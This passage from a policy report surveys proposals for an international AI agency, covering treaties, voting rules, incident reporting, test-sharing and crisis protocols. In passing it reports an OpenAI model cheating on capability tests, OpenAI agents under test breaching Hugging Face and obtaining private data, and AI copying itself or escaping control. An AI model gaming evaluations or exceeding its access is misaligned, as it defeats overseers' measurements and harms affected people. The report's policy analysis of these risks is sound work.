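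No one has built the sealed facility or the device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Governments could therefore find out whether it works long before they agree on what to inspect.

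## Proposals for an international AI agency

Inspectors need an organisation that employs them, receives their findings and decides what to do next. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several such organisations since 2023. The designs differ most in what would start the agency's work and what it could do to a country that breaks the rules.

### Designs from researchers

Two papers from 2023 laid out most of the options. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four separate bodies: a commission of experts to establish the facts, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. In *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted the wider literature into seven institutional models,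 including one for emergencies and one for enforcing restrictions. The UN Panel now does much of what Ho and colleagues proposed for the commission. Nobody has founded the standards organisation, which comes closest to what people mean by an "IAEA for AI".

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one version that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Similarly, in aviation, a UN agency audits each country's aviation authority, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. Under the proposal,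 the organisation would not have to inspect laboratories itself, but it would rely on national regulators being honest. The proposal does not cover military AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s at a declared site.

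The MIRI draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Without such a ban, better training methods could make a limit on compute less effective. A major drawback is that inspectors would have to police scientists' research as well as the use of computers.

A third approach focuses on incentives. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under this proposal, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from states that stayed out.

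Chinese institutions have proposed a design centred on the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) came from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had also worked on Trager's proposal. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, among others. They want the framework to have real authority and work efficiently, and they include a chapter on equal access to AI and the representation of all countries alongside the one on safety. They argue that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate.

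O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would use control of chips to hold an agreement together, while the Chinese framework from the World Internet Conference treats that control as a reason why agreement is difficult.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

The most prominent request from governments is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories. Two of the 22 were Finnish, and one was Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission. By the next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission. Other accounts give 22 countries, apparently because they counted signatures rather than countries.

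Countries in and outside Europe have signed, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

The text published by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, makes separate requests of companies, governments and UN members. Its request to UN members is to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The wording is cautious, since an institution that enables verification may only supply methods and training while governments do the checking, and the power to convene states would not let it stop a training run. Stubb was more direct and urged UN members to take action so that such bodies exist.

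A meeting would still be useful if it happened early enough. Suppose a national institute finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The international institution could confirm the result and call governments together within days to agree on which safeguards to demand and whom to warn. Governments would need a threshold for calling the meeting, a common test and a duty to report the result. Without a common test, government institutes could easily disagree on whether to call the meeting, because they have got different scores from the same model before.

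The call also asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", though only governments can make testing mandatory. A duty to test before deployment would also not have covered some of the models OpenAI was testing around the time of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release them. To cover such models, an agency would need a testing requirement triggered by training or by use inside the company.

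Parts of the call have moved forward without the agency. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and companies committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September text among the efforts that laid the groundwork, although France had not signed that text at its launch. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the participants also pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

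### What the companies asked for

Leading developers asked for international help with slowing down three months before the leaders did. OpenAI's executives first proposed an international authority in May 2023 that would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. Anthropic's engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic's conditions were that several well-funded developers in several countries take part, and that there be agreement on when a pause begins, when it ends and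 who checks compliance.

The following week, OpenAI went further in *Built for broad benefit*, which calls for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts, with the ability to slow frontier development "when needed". The phrase leaves open who would decide when a slowdown is needed, though OpenAI did not propose giving itself or its competitors the power to impose one. In the same post, OpenAI listed an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals. Such a system would speed up the development that the organisation might have to slow.

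Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treated the two posts as one request and described Anthropic as favouring a unilateral slowdown, but Anthropic's conditions suggest the opposite. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that Dario Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. Amodei's September proposal to "pace the frontier" asked developers to act together for the same reason. Bengio told the Security Council that a company that says it would slow down if it could is able to do so, an answer that applies to both companies.

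Critics questioned the motives and realism of the companies, both of which were preparing to sell shares to the public. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's post was more about marketing than about restraining anyone, and that tracking scattered computers and research is far harder than watching nuclear plants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* took the warning seriously but argued that Anthropic had understated how hard the technology would be to control. These criticisms suggest that governments should not let the companies design an agency, though they don't show that an agency is a bad idea.

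### The designs side by side

| | Trager and colleagues (2023) | Chips for Peace (2024) | MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Leaders' call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New international organisation | Commitments among participating states | Treaty | Left to UN members |
| Members | States, certified one by one | States willing to regulate frontier AI | Coalition led by the United States and China | Potentially every UN member |
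| Main powers | Set a minimum standard and check national regulators | Regulation by each state at home | Ban or monitor training, track chips, restrict research | Set standards, enable verification, convene states |
| Trigger | A country falls below the standard | A state stays out | A run above 10²⁴ operations, or forbidden research | AI crosses a capability threshold |
| Benefit of joining | Trade with other members | A share of AI's benefits, and access to chips | Protection against a rival's superintelligence | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
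| Penalty | Lost trade, possibly lost chips | Lost chips | From trade restrictions up to force | None mentioned |

The leaders' call does not mention votes or funding either. Its signatories could easily support it because it specifies so little. MIRI's draft is far more detailed, and no government has adopted it.

### Both leading powers

An agency without the United States and China would have little to inspect, because the two countries host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers.

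American opposition is the more obvious difficulty. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A later president could take another view, but a treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. China says it wants an institution centred on the UN, but it has not said it would open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

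The General Assembly could create an AI body by majority vote, as it created the Panel, without ratification by states. The body could set standards and hold meetings, but it would have no right to inspect facilities, because that requires states' consent, normally through a treaty.

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 shows how a ratification requirement can keep a treaty from taking effect. To bind all the important countries, negotiators provided that it would take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, so it is still not in force. Yet its preparatory commission has built about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI treaty could likewise make its limits depend on American and Chinese ratification but let a preparatory body develop tests and train inspectors before then.

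Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviewed, think broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint. A smaller meeting may be the best place to seek an agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

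### Reasons for everyone else to join

A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting a limit on frontier training, but it also sees little benefit. The proposals therefore offer such countries access to AI, trade or expertise. Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and used two of the same incentives. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

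Protecting the ozone layer was easier, because a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it and could soon sell replacements. Nobody has a safe replacement for the most capable AI models. Trade restrictions on a large country could also backfire. China suspended most of its 2025 export controls on rare earths but could bring them back if other countries cut off its supply of chips.

Access to models costs less to provide than a cash reward, and a developer can offer it through its own servers without handing over the weights. But the supplier's government can cut it off. The American order of June 2026, which ended foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, made any future promise of access less believable. A treaty could address this by allowing a supplier to end access only after the agency finds a violation, but the United States would then have to give up a source of leverage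 it has just used.

### Access to companies

Treaties bind governments, but private companies own most frontier models, so member states would have to pass laws that require developers to admit inspectors, keep records and hand over test results. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works this way, and its inspectors regularly visit privately owned chemical plants.

The American law that implements that convention shows how a powerful member can limit inspections. Officials need a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in, and the president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The second exception would be much more damaging in AI, because the government could argue that almost any leading model matters to national security.

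The leaders call for evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". A treaty would have to define that access. At a minimum, evaluators would need versions of a model without its safeguards, enough time and computing power to test them, and access while the model is still in the laboratory. If each company decides the details, evaluators will be in the same position as the testing institutes are now.

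### Voting faster than consensus allows

The UN Panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, their capacity will grow 6 to 23 times in the 18 months that an agency might take to revise a capability threshold. Formal amendments can take much longer. In 2005, governments agreed to strengthen the treaty on protecting nuclear material, and the change came into force in 2016.

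Existing organisations have found several ways to decide more quickly.

| Rule | Where governments use it | Who can stop a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Most UN negotiations on AI | Any participant |
| Weighted votes, with 85% needed | Major changes at the International Monetary Fund | The United States, with about 16.5% |
| Two-thirds, including most rich and most developing countries | Tighter limits under the Montreal Protocol | Just over a third of those voting, or half of either group |
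| Simple majority | Findings of non-compliance at the IAEA | Half of the members voting |
| Approval unless three-quarters object | Surprise inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 council members |

The Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening limits would suit a compute limit well. Once members vote to tighten the limit on a chemical already covered, the change binds all of them after about six months, without ratification by any parliament. As training methods improve, an AI agency could lower its compute limit in the same way. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept this if others could outvote them both, so they might insist that each of them approve any change. That would bring back the veto for new limits, but the veto need not extend to inspections.

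The chemical weapons rule is better for inspections. A member that suspects another can demand an inspection at any site, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government has no vote, so it would need 31 other council members to stop the inspection. But no member has ever asked for one, partly because a wrong accusation is embarrassing and invites another in return. An AI agency should probably let its own staff choose some sites at random, so that an inspection does not amount to an accusation.

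### When the violator has a veto

If an agency reports a violation to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States or China could veto any penalty against itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly solved this problem by making sanctions return within 30 days of a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. An AI treaty could similarly have members sell chips or grant access to models for six months at a time, with each arrangement lapsing unless the agency certified that the buyer was complying.

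This would put much more pressure on China than on the United States, since American companies design the leading chips and own most of them. The United States would feel it only if the Netherlands and Taiwan were willing to withhold chipmaking machines and chips from their most important ally, which is hard to imagine. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that each country bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements, a penalty it could impose by itself. A large market such as the EU could hurt an American developer without any international vote.

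Between the two leading powers, the main penalty for a violation would be that the other side stops complying. This deters cheating only if the other side learns of violations quickly. Suppose inspectors discover a forbidden 100-day training run on day 30. If they must inform every member immediately, the rival government has 70 days to protest, cut off supplies or restart its own training before the model is finished. If a board must first agree on the finding and takes 90 days, the rival government learns of the run 20 days after it ends. The agency's inspectors should therefore report facts to all members automatically and leave their interpretation to the board.

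Reciprocating a violation can end an agreement, as it did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. It failed to change Russian behaviour and withdrew in 2019.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to rely on threats instead. In their strategy, as Hatz summarises it, each power deters the others from pursuing superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage their AI infrastructure. An agency might make this less dangerous, because a government with reliable reports about a rival's data centres has less reason to attack them on suspicion. It could not remove the danger, since no proposal offers a way to force either country to comply. A realistic agency would aim to expose cheating early and make it expensive.

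### Objections

Some people fear that an agency would be too strong. If it could stop any large training run, it would have great power over the world economy, and a government that gained control of it could use it against competitors. This worry is greatest when the agency also builds AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, revive the 1946 idea that an international body should control the dangerous technology itself. Whoever ran that body would have no rival to restrain them. The reply is to separate the two functions, as with the IAEA, which inspects enrichment plants but does not run a weapons programme. Courts, fixed terms for senior officials and a treaty that expires unless members renew it would limit the agency further.

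A second complaint is that an agreement would freeze the leaders' advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan, arguing that a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. How much an AI agreement would do this depends on where governments set the limit on training. If it is just above the largest training run so far, countries that are behind can catch up while the leaders wait. If it is far below, as in MIRI's draft, nobody can train a model as good as the best existing ones, so their owners stay ahead. Leaders could compensate the others with guaranteed access to those models, or agree to retire the most powerful ones. They would have to do so at the start, whereas the Baruch Plan put the American concession last.

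Companies might also capture the agency. They employ most of the experts, and inspectors who hope for a job at a laboratory may be reluctant to offend it. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on industry-led standards "with or without government support", and an agency short of staff could easily adopt whatever standards they produced. Rules on moving between the agency and the companies would help, and so would an independent budget. A levy of 0.1% on the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026 would raise $527 million, roughly the size of the IAEA's regular budget. Governments should collect it as a tax, so that a company unhappy with an inspection cannot withhold payment.

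Finally, an agency may arrive too late. The IAEA's statute took effect more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and its inspectors didn't get adequate powers until much later. Aguirre welcomes calls for coordination but wants every country to act immediately by licensing developers, holding their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halting work on recursive self-improvement. Governments can pass national laws faster than they can set up an agency, but a country that halts this work at home still needs to know whether its rivals have halted too. Governments can also start preparing an inspectorate while they pass their own laws.

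## Partial arrangements: what could work without a universal agency

Governments could do some of an agency's work without founding one. They might agree on what counts as an AI accident, outlaw a few uses of AI, or adopt stricter rules within a small group of countries. Each arrangement's value depends on whether the United States and China must both join, how much verification it needs, what outsiders gain or lose, and how much of it already exists.

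### Shared incident reports

If an AI agent deletes patient records at a hospital in Brazil, and an agent using the same model deletes a bank's files in Poland a week later, nobody will notice the pattern unless both reports reach someone who compares them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal from May 2026, would therefore count patterns as well as single events. Governments would also work out in advance who has which data, since otherwise an incident could qualify for a joint response without anyone realising it.

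Some procedures for reporting AI incidents already exist. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But a company can have to report one event to both the EU and California, under different definitions, while the country where the damage happened receives no report.

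In September 2026 OpenAI proposed common severity levels for incidents. An OpenAI official told Axios that the standards should cover tests before release as well as accidents in the real world (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). Including tests matters because the Hugging Face breach began in one.

Governments already have a similar system for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. The criteria for an AI incident might be that it did serious harm, that the model's behaviour surprised its developer, that it affected another country, and that the developer had trouble stopping it.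 When the OpenAI model entered an Australian government service in June 2026, it did little known harm, but the incident would probably have met the second and third criteria.

A duty to report works badly if honest reporting hurts those who do it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A developer that reports an escaped agent may likewise lose customers to a competitor that hides one. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own unintentional mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, concludes that nobody has yet put AI incident reporting into practice on a wide scale.

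Incident reporting needs less verification than most forms of cooperation because victims can report too. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its servers four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Countries could start sharing reports without the United States or China, though they would miss many of the accidents that happen inside laboratories. The planned American-Chinese incident channel could fill part of that gap. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends that civilian agencies run the channel and that clear attacks by one state on another be handled elsewhere.

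### Red lines and a ban on AI-made biological weapons

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with clear prohibitions and robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists ten Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI among them. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

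The campaign's short statement does not specify the lines. The Future Society (2026), one of the campaign's organisers, reports that one closed session at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance, was about building a shared understanding of which risks are unacceptable.

The campaign cites biological weapons and human cloning as precedents, but cloning is a weaker one than it sounds. Governments at the UN disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A smaller group, the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), had already agreed on a binding protocol against cloning human beings, which it opened for signature in 1998. Many countries have also banned such cloning by national law.

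Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments have already accepted one, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids developing such weapons by any method. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires every state to outlaw such work by private groups. The United States and China both voted for it.

A useful agreement would add the missing duty on AI developers. Each government would require its developers to test whether new models can help with biological weapons, add safeguards to those that can, and keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. The last requirement would be hard for China, whose companies compete largely through open-weight models. The United States and China would both have to accept it, since a terrorist could download a model from whichever country stayed out.

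The Security Council could build on Resolution 1540, which leaves each state to write its own law. That would be closer to the positions of Russia and the United States than an international regulator would be, though either country could still veto it.

The red-lines campaign also wants to prohibit dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, such as copying themselves without permission. Such a ban is harder to obey than a ban on designing a virus, because the developer has to prevent behaviour it may not have predicted. Inspectors also cannot certify that a model will never do it. Governments could more easily require a developer to stop a system that copies itself and report the event.

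### Accepting another country's tests

Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted one another's safety tests on chemicals, so a company that tests a pesticide in one country can use the results in the others.

1. Governments agree on a method for each test.
2. They set rules for how laboratories work and keep records.
3. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and experts from other countries periodically check its inspectors.
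4. Members accept data from any laboratory that passes, but each decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

The last step makes this attractive for AI. France could accept a British finding about what a model can do and still set a stricter limit on its use. A country with no testing institute could rely on results it would otherwise lack.

The testing institutes are not ready for this, because testers following their joint guidance could still give the same model different scores. Some models are also hard for anyone to measure. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that in June 2026 METR could not reliably measure an OpenAI model's capabilities because the model cheated too much on tests.

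Relying on another country's results also removes a second chance to find a mistake. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time. If three countries test independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them accept the third's result, the chance is 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because institutes that use the same methods tend to make the same errors. Even so, governments should probably accept one another's results for routine tests but repeat the tests for the most serious dangers.

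American secrecy could be a further obstacle. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October 2026 whether the unpublished American testing framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, allies would have to trust American results that they could not repeat. Industry is also working on compatibility. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices fit together across organisations and countries.

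Shared testing can be useful even if neither leading power joins, because members could start with open-weight models. Developers in non-member countries would lose little, since they could still pay for a test in a member country.

### Binding law with a limited membership

The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

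Twenty countries and the EU have signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are, such as Norway or Switzerland. If the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

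Its exemptions exclude much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
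- Governments must address the risks from private companies, but can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents were under test, so the convention would apply only if the test could interfere with human rights. The agents obtained private data, so a lawyer could argue that the test met this condition, but the outcome would depend on how each country reads the clause. Countries have already made different choices about companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

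The convention has no inspectors or fines. Members set up their own oversight bodies and, within two years of joining, report on what they have done. They can leave with three months' notice. A country that did not help write the text, such as China, can join only by invitation, which every existing party must approve. The convention shows that governments on different continents can agree on a binding AI treaty, but they did so by requiring little of frontier developers.

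The EU's AI Act requires much more and has stronger means of enforcement. A developer anywhere in the world must comply if it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model's sale.

The Act has influenced American companies. According to OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, the company was the first in the United States to sign the EU's code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also on the first list of signatories in August 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

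A safety assessment written for Europe can improve a model everywhere, because companies usually sell the same model in many countries. But they can also withhold a model from European companies, as Meta did in 2024 with the versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images. The reach of the EU's AI Act therefore depends on how much a company wants European customers. The Act also exempts military AI and models that serve only scientific research, and it gives Europe little hold over a model that a developer uses only inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

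### How two small groups spread their rules

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. Members later extended its trade restrictions from the chemicals to goods that contained them, such as refrigerators, so a country that stayed out would lose export markets. South Korea, a growing exporter of such goods, joined in 1992, and the trade rules are usually seen as a major reason.

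Members also considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them. They concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell these goods from others. An AI agreement that restricted goods made with AI would have the same problem, since a car designed with a forbidden model looks like any other car. Its members would do better to restrict things they can recognise, such as chips or access to a model.

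The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, shows how a group without a treaty can exert pressure. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but experts from member countries visit other members, read their laws, interview officials and banks, and rate how well their controls against money laundering work.

In 2000 the FATF began to name uncooperative countries, and foreign banks became more reluctant to do business with them. It had listed 23 by the end of 2001, and all of them had changed their rules enough to leave the list by October 2006. One was Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants and some 400 banks that existed mostly on paper. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that being on the FATF's milder "grey list" reduced a country's foreign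 capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the FATF's standards, but adopting the rules has proved easier than enforcing them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had adequate rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still did badly at putting them into practice.

The Financial Action Task Force's method suits AI because its reviewers examine regulators, so no foreign inspector has to see a company's model weights. Its pressure on countries would be harder to reproduce, because they had no good substitute for the world's main banks, whereas a country that loses access to American models can download Chinese ones.

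### A coalition led by the United States

OpenAI has suggested several forms of an American-led group. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support one that included China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). On 1 July Sam Altman proposed a forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

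The September version, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, is more modest. The American testing institute, CAISI, would develop technical standards with national industry bodies and with institutes in countries such as Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The standards would not be licences, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects:

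- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors, and how much research inside a company runs autonomously;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate review by people;
- how to classify, track and report incidents.

A standard for the first of these would be valuable, because a test of a finished model reveals little about how much of the developer's research is still supervised by people. However, a developer could ignore the standard unless its government made it compulsory.

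OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents legislation in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework. A coalition could copy rules that already apply to American developers, so those companies would face few new duties.

Altman's July proposal used access to American models as leverage, which the September standards lack. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models had just weakened that leverage. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had given European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Claude Mythos 5 model for finding flaws in software. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The government lifted the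 order on 1 July, the day Altman's article appeared.

Allies may still join, because being in the group is better than being left out. But OpenAI stands to gain from a group whose members receive its product, so the governments should write the conditions of membership themselves.

### Middle powers with their own models

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", build frontier models together. They think a few could start by pooling compute, energy, talent and data. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and another member might bring more chips. The partners would have models that the US government could not switch off, and a say in training and testing them.

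Compute is the main difficulty. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI compute, and they expect a large gap until at least 2030. If the United States has roughly 72% of the world's AI compute, Europe has about 7%. Five American companies together own more than 70% of the world's total, an average of about 14% each, which would be twice Europe's share. Those companies also own some of Europe's data centres.

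Distributed training could link data centres in several countries, but its newer methods remain unproven for the largest models. The partnership might therefore aim for a model somewhat behind the leading ones. Such a model could still protect public services, and building it could give the partnership's members experts who know how frontier training works.

Chatham House points to two earlier steps towards a joint frontier model: the EU's plans for shared AI infrastructure and a Brazilian programme that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners. Neither has yet produced such a model.

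A partnership could make AI development safer or more dangerous. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that governments working together would feel less short-term pressure than rival companies, but they accept that this would not make a partnership safe by default. It would add another developer to the race, and model weights stored in several countries are harder to guard. Members could reduce both risks by agreeing on release rules and security before they start training. They would need to check one another's sites, which is easier among allies than between rivals.

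### Treaties that wait for other countries

A government that would limit its AI developers only if its rivals did the same can sign a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. It then doesn't risk holding back alone. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications before it could take effect, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered.

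An AI treaty could use compute. The table uses shares of the largest known AI supercomputers as of March 2025, when the United States had 75%, China 15% and all other countries 10%.

| Share that members must host | Could it take effect without the United States? | Could it take effect without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | No | Yes |
| 90% | No | No |

With these shares, any threshold above 85% assures both leading powers that neither will be bound alone. It also lets either one block the treaty, as has happened with the nuclear test ban. Negotiators should use figures from a past year, as the Montreal Protocol did, so that nobody can change the result by building or hiding data centres.

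A country whose ratification is indispensable can also ask for concessions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. When the United States refused, Russia, with 17%, became essential. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. China might similarly ask for chips in return for ratifying an AI agreement.

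Other conditional treaties would take effect only after a specified event. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed that countries agree to halt unsafe training once AI comes close to escaping human control. A government that thinks this is decades away gives up little by signing. But when that point arrives, the leading developer will have the most to gain from continuing, and so the most reason to dispute the test. Such a treaty would need to name the test and the people who run it before anyone knows whose model will fail.

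Conditions make an agreement easier to join but don't help detect cheating afterwards. A limit on AI training needs the same inspections whether it takes effect immediately or in five years.

### Protocols for a crisis

Governments can also agree on how to respond to an emergency before they agree on anything else. A protocol for an AI agent spreading through computers in several countries might work as follows.

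1. The developer alerts the testing institute in its own country and hands over the agent's records.
2. The institute sends partners the technical signs by which they can recognise the agent.
3. A team from several institutes works out how it spreads and how to stop it.
4. Each government uses its own emergency powers to make data centres shut it down.
5. The governments publish a joint account of the cause.

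Chatham House thinks the network of testing institutes is the best place to host such teams, which would first include allies that already share intelligence. Joint investigations would help governments agree on who or what caused a crisis.

Other organisations could prepare for crises in their own fields. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its arrangements to cover a market crash caused by AI. These steps need no treaty and little verification beforehand, though investigators would need access to the developer's records after a crisis.

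Chatham House also wants governments to draft treaties before a crisis. They would settle the main duties and wording, divide each text into parts that they can match to the crisis, and use existing bodies to enforce it. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added the cooling gases known as HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed.

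That draft could rely on the Montreal Protocol's fund, voting system and nearly universal membership, but an AI text would have no equivalent. The Council of Europe's convention could be a partial substitute, because its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. A protocol on frontier AI emergencies could draw in the convention's signatories, including the United States, though China would still need to be invited.

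### Do small groups deepen the split?

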